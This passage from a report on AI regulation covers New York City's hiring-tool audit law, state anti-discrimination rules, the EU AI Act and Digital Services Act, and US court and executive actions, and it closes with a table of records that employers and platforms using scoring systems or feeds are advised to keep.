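New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check certain hiring tools every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law does not set a ratio that a tool must reach. It covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found only 18 published audits. It could not establish how many of the others were breaking the law and how many had concluded that it did not apply to them.

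Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but enforcement has been weak. The city's consumer agency reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The state comptroller's auditors examined the same companies for a December 2025 report and found at least 17 possible cases.

Several states regulate discriminatory results more directly. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI with a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing employment law to automated decisions and make an employer's bias testing, or lack of it, relevant to its defence. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 2026 from citing their use of AI as a defence against a discrimination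 claim.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 requiring developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and continued to debate its terms, so an operator there should work from the current text rather than summaries of the original.

The federal government has tried to override such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and his order criticised Colorado's law by name. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, which stays in force unless Congress or a court displaces it.

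### European duties

European discrimination law shifts the burden of proof earlier than Title VII does. Once a person presents facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that it did not discriminate, as the Dutch benefits office had to. To justify indirect discrimination, it must show that its practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. These rules already apply to decisions made with AI.

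The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Its high-risk category includes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The company that builds such a system must manage its risks, examine the training data for bias, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. It may process sensitive data such as ethnicity where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards.

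The organisation that uses the system must follow the builder's instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, monitor how it performs and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Public bodies and some private users, including lenders that score individuals' creditworthiness, must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before first using it.

A 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

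Feeds come under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess each year whether their services, including their ranking systems, create systemic risks, such as negative effects on civic discourse and elections. They must take reasonable measures against the risks they find, pay for an independent audit and offer a feed that does not depend on profiling. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover.

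The Digital Services Act does not define a negative effect on civic discourse or say how large an effect is acceptable, so a platform could report how much hostile content it removed without measuring whether its ranking made users dislike their political opponents more. In December 2023 the European Commission opened an investigation into X that covered risks to civic discourse and the effectiveness of Community Notes. A year later it opened one into TikTok's handling of election risks after Romania's presidential vote. The Commission's first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for a deceptive verification badge, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. The obstacles to researchers matter indirectly for polarisation, because outsiders need data to test whether a feed contributes to it.

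### Why political division has fewer claimants

A rejected job applicant can support a discrimination claim with the lost opportunity, membership in a protected group and a comparison of selection rates. Someone who feels angrier after months on a social network has no equivalent claim, because American law does not treat a change in political feeling as an injury. The harm is also small for each person and spread across the public.

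American platforms also have constitutional protection. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders posts according to its own content standards. The Court left open whether this protection covers a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. A law against ranking by engagement would therefore raise a different constitutional issue from a law requiring a platform to show particular opinions.

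The main federal rule for chatbots is a July 2025 executive order that allows agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers and acknowledging uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless a user asks for them or can readily see them. Guidance from that December told agencies to put these requirements into contracts and to obtain documents such as usage policies and summaries of the model's training and limits.

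The order does not govern chatbots sold to the public, and it gives ordinary users no right to sue. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to avoid. A vendor can prepare by keeping its model's results on mirrored requests, but there is no agreed score for telling a neutral model from a slanted one.

### Records an operator should keep

The gaps in the Workday case suggest what an employer should record. If nobody knows whether the software scored an applicant, neither side can show how it affected that person. The table covers scoring systems and feeds.

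| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Purpose, target and unacceptable side effects, dated before launch | What the operator intended |
| Every version of the model, prompt, weights and cut-off, with dates | Which system made a decision |
| Features switched on for each job, and each applicant's score | Whether the AI affected the applicant |
| Results of each stage, with the reviewer's decision and its time | Whether the software or a person caused a gap |
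| Group membership, stored apart from the scoring system | Whether there is a disparity |
| Evidence that scores predict performance | Business necessity |
| Alternatives tested, with their accuracy, gap and cost | Whether a less discriminatory option existed |
| Reasons for each correction, and the evidence available then | Whether the operator changed results to reach a racial target |
| For a feed, experiments on users from each political side | Whether the operator assessed the risk of division |

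US federal rules require private employers to keep hiring records for at least one year and, if someone files a charge, until the matter is resolved. California requires employers to keep records of automated decisions for four years. The EU's six-month minimum for logs is too short to rely on because a lawsuit can last much longer. But data protection law forbids keeping personal data without a reason, so the operator should set a retention period for each kind of record and suspend deletion when it receives a complaint.

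An employer that buys hiring software should also secure access to the applicant data by contract. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because the company had no legal right to obtain those data on demand. Some customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. A contract can specify who stores scores and settings, for how long, and how quickly each party must supply them.

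The same order let Workday keep its bias tests confidential because its lawyers had selected the data and the tests were run to provide legal advice. Workday did have to produce its workforce reports, because it used the same AI tools in its own hiring. Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests so that the tests can stay confidential. But an employer that wants to prove its system is fair will generally have to disclose the tests it relies on. It can run routine tests that it is prepared to show a court, an auditor or an applicant, and ask its lawyers for separate tests when it needs confidential advice.
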